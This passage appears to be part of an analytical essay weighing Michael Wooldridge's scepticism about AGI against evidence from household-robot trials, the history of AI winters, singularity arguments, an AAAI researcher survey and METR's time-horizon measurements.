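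The most relevant result of 2026 comes from the robot maker Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. This measure is stricter than the π0.5 paper's, because a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%, so the dataset greatly improved performance, as the data explanation predicts. But a robot with a 56% chance of success at each job would complete three in a row only about 18% of the time.

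Unfamiliar equipment is still difficult for robots. The model in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) had almost nothing about air fryers in its training data. When asked to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and after several such sessions it could learn to generate the instructions itself. This is real progress on situations outside the training data, but it took a good deal of human help.

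Tau Robotics in San Francisco sells the service closest to Wooldridge's test. In *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, Maxam (2026) writes that the company charges selected applicants $30 an hour and usually sends two robots. A person operates each one remotely, with help from AI. If the cleaning is adequate, the arms and cameras are already good enough for at least some of the work. Brooks is more pessimistic about the hardware and forecasts that robots' usable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

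Robots may have got further in workplaces, where rooms and tasks vary less. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports that the company Dyna has previewed a robot designed to load washers, fold towels and chop vegetables without human assistance. Dyna says hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use its technology. These places employ many people on low wages, so robots may be close to doing some minimum-wage tasks, but Wooldridge's marker requires one system that can do anything a minimum-wage worker could.

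| Part of the kitchen test | Evidence by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Work in an unfamiliar home | π0.5 in three homes, Figure's robots in 30 | Yes, but unreliably |
| Find the kitchen | Neither trial scored this | Not shown |
| Clean it | π0.5 moved dishes to the sink, put items away and wiped up spills | In part |
| Load the dishwasher | Neither trial scored this | Not shown |

Finding the kitchen can be hard for a robot. Black and colleagues list moving between rooms and remembering where things are stored among the tasks for which their model needed a better memory. Physical Intelligence announced such a memory in March 2026, for tasks longer than ten minutes. Wooldridge's claim was therefore right about the whole job in June 2025, and these results don't overturn it, but robots can now do several parts of the job that he made sound far off.

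### Does AI need hands to matter?

A critic could accept all this and deny that it matters much. An AI that proves theorems, writes software and designs drugs could transform research and much of the economy without doing any physical work itself. It could instruct people where the work needs hands, and it might even do the research needed to build robots that can clean a kitchen.

Wooldridge's best reply is that physical work would then limit how fast everything else could go. If a ten-year drug project involved four years of analysis and planning and six years of experiments and trials, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would cut the project to six years. That is about 1.7 times as fast, however intelligent the AI was. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding an organisation to work on the safety of physical AI, make the underlying point when they write that digital intelligence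 "acts on the physical world only through human hands". It would still be constrained by how many people were available to do the physical work and how fast they worked.

The reply has limits, because a better planner might need fewer experiments, and mathematics and software involve hardly any physical work. Speeding up much of science by a factor of 1.7 would also be an enormous change. Wooldridge can accept all of this, since his argument from the physical world is about whether a machine can do everything a person can, and an AI could upend the economy well before it could do that. In the same article as the kitchen claim, he calls software agents AI's most exciting commercial frontier and warns about jobs in coding.

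## Why he distrusts predictions that AGI is near

Wooldridge doubts predictions that machines will soon gain the abilities they lack, such as that robots, which are still bad at kitchen work, will be good at it within a few years. He doubts them largely because earlier predictions turned out to be wrong. In his 2025 article, he described most of his career as "telling people to calm down about artificial intelligence".

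### Two booms and two winters

The first AI researchers wanted machines that could do anything a person can do, and early progress was fast enough that some of them seriously predicted success by 2000. Wooldridge recalls this in *Should we fear The Terminator?* (2020), an article he wrote for his college, Hertford, and adds that doubters still use those predictions to ridicule the field.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in it collapse after high expectations. *The road to conscious machines* (Krzanowski, 2021), a review of Wooldridge's book of the same name, describes two. The mathematician James Lighthill helped bring on the first with a damning report for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. The field recovered with expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules and used logic to draw conclusions from them. A rule might state, for example,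 which symptoms point to which infection. These systems failed badly on simple common-sense questions, and the second winter came in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The most ambitious expert system was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 to capture everyday human knowledge. Its knowledge was patchy and its answers unpredictable. *Can a machine think?* (Curtis, 2020), another review of the book, repeats Wooldridge's joke that computer scientists measure bogus claims in micro-Lenats because nothing could be as bogus as a whole Lenat.

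Wooldridge entered the field at about the time of the second AI winter, an experience that shaped many researchers of his generation. In March 2025 AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, including Wooldridge and Rodney Brooks (AAAI, 2025). Its chapter on safety describes how the field, after several winters, "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and left such speculation to outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This habit prevents false promises, but people who avoid forecasting get little practice at it and may remain cautious after the evidence has changed.

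In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the same report, Brooks argues that every hype bubble bursts because "the essence of hype is that it is beyond reality". That is true by definition, so it doesn't help identify which forecasts are hype. His example of self-driving trucks is more useful. Social scientists studied what would happen to displaced drivers, but no such trucks were on the road by the predicted date.

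Two failed booms are also a small sample. If you know only that something has failed in all *n* attempts so far, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts its chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in four after two failures. So the record alone is a reason to expect the present boom to fail, but hardly a reason to dismiss it, and the calculation ignores everything people know about what current systems can do.

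In the same history, neural networks failed for decades before they worked. They go back to the 1940s, and Wooldridge recalls in his college article that many researchers considered them a dead end as late as 2000. They succeeded once researchers had better training methods, cheap computing power and large amounts of data. In *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, Bi (2025) credits him with the view that many of AI's abandoned ideas were too early rather than wrong. If he is right, past failures are better evidence about timing than about whether an approach can ever work.

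### Commercial pressure and a possible disaster

Wooldridge has also described another way the boom could end. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) reports his prediction that the rush to get AI products to market will lead to a major disaster, such as a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles or an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He thinks such a failure could permanently damage public trust and stifle interest in the technology.

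Unlike the earlier winters, which came because AI systems could do too little, this one would come from companies using systems for important purposes before understanding them well enough. The warning is therefore compatible with rapid progress and isn't evidence that general AI is hard to build. A disaster would delay AGI only if it stopped research as well as sales.

Commercial pressure is a separate reason to discount some forecasts. A company that needs to raise billions of dollars benefits when investors believe AGI is near, so its leaders' confidence is weaker evidence than the same confidence from someone with no financial stake. But discounting their forecasts doesn't show that AGI is far away.

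### The runaway loop

Wooldridge is most scathing about the singularity, a hypothetical event in which machines rapidly become much smarter than people. Harris explains in *Summary* that it would start with someone building an AI system that can improve itself. Each round of improvement would make the system better at improving itself, so it could go further in the next round. *The Road to Conscious Machines* has a section titled "The Singularity is Bullshit", in which, according to Krzanowski, Wooldridge writes that there is no chance of the singularity happening soon, if at all.

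His main argument in the book, according to *Michael Wooldridge* (2021), a reader's note on it, is that AI is limited by software, which develops much more slowly than hardware. He argues that predictions of a singularity, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

This is a reasonable objection to anyone who derives a date for AGI from a chart of chip speeds, since a faster chip only finishes the same program sooner. But in his own history of neural networks, Wooldridge credits cheap computing power with helping to make them work, so hardware was part of the limit. The objection also doesn't address the possibility that AI could speed up its own improvement. If software improves slowly because people write it slowly, a machine that is good at writing AI software would remove that obstacle.

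The loop accelerates only if each round adds more ability than the one before. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability. If every later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points. If every later round adds 120% as much, the total passes 250 points after ten rounds and keeps accelerating. The percentage would be lower if improvements became harder to find or the system had to wait for slow experiments and new chips. Nobody knows whether it would be above or below 100%, so the hardware argument isn't enough to dismiss the loop outright.

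The college article gives two further reasons. One is that AI techniques all aimed at narrow tasks, such as driving a car or playing a particular game, so the field had made very little progress towards general AI. This was a fair description of most AI before large language models, but not of the models themselves. The other is an analogy he borrows from Brooks. The Boeing 747 surprised nobody, because it came out of a long, expensive and careful engineering process rather than someone's shed. General AI, if possible at all, would take longer still.

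The analogy works well against the idea that superintelligent machines might suddenly appear without anyone having tried to build them. But the leading AI companies are now carrying out a long and expensive engineering process with general AI as the stated aim. They also know less about what they are building than Boeing did about the 747. GPT-3, for example, surprised researchers with abilities that nobody had designed.

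In the interview with Bi, Wooldridge calls the runaway story "deeply implausible". He complains that it draws attention away from other risks, and suggests that it appeals to something primal, as *Frankenstein* does, because a creation turns on its creator. These remarks may explain why people like the story and why it can be harmful, but they don't show that it is false. He also fairly explains why serious people worry about it. A very unlikely event can deserve attention if it would be the worst thing ever to happen, so it matters how unlikely he thinks this one is.

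His doubts about the loop are also separate from his doubts about AGI. Someone could expect machines to match people at every mental task within twenty years and still think improvement would then continue at an ordinary pace.

### His changes of mind

Wooldridge says he began to take general AI seriously with GPT-3 in June 2020. But in his college article, published five months later, he doesn't mention the model and concludes that "we still don't know where to start". He may have written the article earlier, or he may have taken longer to recognize GPT-3's significance than his account suggests.

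In his 2022 commentary Wooldridge wrote that progress in AI had repeatedly surprised him. By December 2023 he thought cognitive general AI was much closer than the full version. In June 2025 he called the progress of the previous five years, a period that starts almost exactly with GPT-3, "genuinely remarkable", but in the same article he still considered human-like machines a distant prospect. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the advances of the second half of 2026.

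In her April 2020 review, Curtis mentions two abilities that the book treated as far beyond machines: understanding a story well enough to answer questions about it, and interpreting what is really happening in a picture. Within about four years, chatbots were doing both for ordinary users, though not always correctly.

The argument from past hype is that enthusiasts have been wrong before, so we should expect them to be wrong again. But Wooldridge, a sceptic, has also been wrong, because AI has repeatedly moved faster than he expected. An unbiased forecaster should find that AI moves faster than expected about as often as it moves more slowly. Such a forecaster would have only a 1 in 16 chance of seeing four independent developments in a row beat expectations, so a bias towards caution would be the likelier explanation for such a run. People remember surprises better than non-events, so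 this arithmetic is only a rough guide. Still, anyone who counts past errors against enthusiasts should count them against sceptics too.

Wooldridge's record gives more reason to shorten his timeline for mental tasks than for physical ones. The surprises that changed his mind were mainly about language, while his judgement that housework would remain difficult for robots has held up better so far.

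### Forecasts without dates

Wooldridge seems never to have given a date or a probability for general AI, apart from his correct forecast for the augmented language model. He has used phrases such as "a distant prospect" and "not any time soon" for the more demanding versions.

Phrases such as "distant" are hard to score. If a robot cleans unfamiliar kitchens reliably in 2035, one reader will think Wooldridge was wrong in 2025, and another will say that ten years is a long time in computing. Probabilities avoid this problem. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. It can't be calculated for a word like "distant". If AGI on an agreed definition arrives by 2035, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it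 doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.36.

The leaders of AI companies are often vague about AGI. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on his personal blog that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (Witte, Lee and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line as an example of the industry's optimism. Altman was claiming know-how and gave no date for AGI, and his qualification, "as we have traditionally understood it", leaves the definition open. Five months later Wooldridge wrote that AI was nowhere near replicating human intelligence and behaviour. The two men plainly disagree in outlook, but a company could know how to build something and still be years from finishing it.

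Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which would work through a computer and have no body of its own. That is close to cognitive general AI. But Amodei gave only an earliest date, so he would not be proved wrong if 2026 passed without powerful AI.

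In the survey for the AAAI report, a majority of those who answered the questions on hype supported a public repository of predictions about AI, with regular checks on their accuracy.

### What 475 researchers thought

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents to the same survey thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this result. The headline mentions language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general.

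The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them in academia and a fifth of them students. They chose which themes to answer, so the 76% is a share of only those who answered the AGI question. The number who answered it is unclear, but about 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on hype and 31% those on embodied AI. If the AGI question drew a similar share, about 150 to 260 people answered it, and about 110 to 200 of them were doubtful. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to choose that theme.

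The question was about method, not timing, so a researcher could doubt that larger versions of current systems would be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea by 2030. Most respondents thought something was missing. About 62% estimated that a system would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, to reach human-level reasoning.

The 76% figure comes from a survey of the wider AAAI community, so Wooldridge's place on the panel doesn't make it his own view, though his view seems similar. In *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, Bi lists part of their conversation under the heading "Why Foundation Models Won't Lead to AGI". Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as LLMs. The panel's report does not treat AGI as unreachable, however, and its chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines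 that act in the world at a human level or beyond.

### Doubling every 3.6 months

All these opinions date from before the end of March 2026, and newer measurements give some reason to question them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

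Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's rate, perhaps because the newer tasks are harder. The table projects further growth from 27 hours at METR's rate and at half that rate.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | about 270 hours | about 86 hours |
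| November 2028 | about 2,700 hours | about 270 hours |
| November 2029 | about 28,000 hours | about 860 hours |

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so at METR's rate a model would manage more than a year's work by late 2028. At half that rate, it would manage about seven weeks' work. A modest error in the growth rate therefore makes a tenfold difference within two years, and nobody can know that the rate will hold. The 28,000 hours in the last row equal nearly 14 years of one person's work, and no evaluator could hire people to measure how long such a task takes.

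The time horizon also uses a 50% success rate, which is low for most jobs. A system with that success rate would complete five independent tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can often check the answers. METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but even a time horizon of a year would not show that a robot can load a dishwasher.

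METR's measurements still pose a problem for Wooldridge's case against the loop. He argued that slow progress in software would hold AI back, and METR is measuring how quickly machines are improving at software work. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

Forecasters who follow these results still disagree. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and the speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. Two weeks later Ege Erdil, who also wrote the 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox, gave 2040 as his median estimate for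 full automation in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

The ten-year gap partly reflects different targets. An AI could match the best expert in every field while people still did much of the economy's work, because full automation also requires machines that can do physical work and companies to build and install them. Both forecasts could therefore come true. Erdil's median might fit Wooldridge's "distant prospect". But Erdil, the more cautious of the two, also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is far too high for something "deeply implausible".
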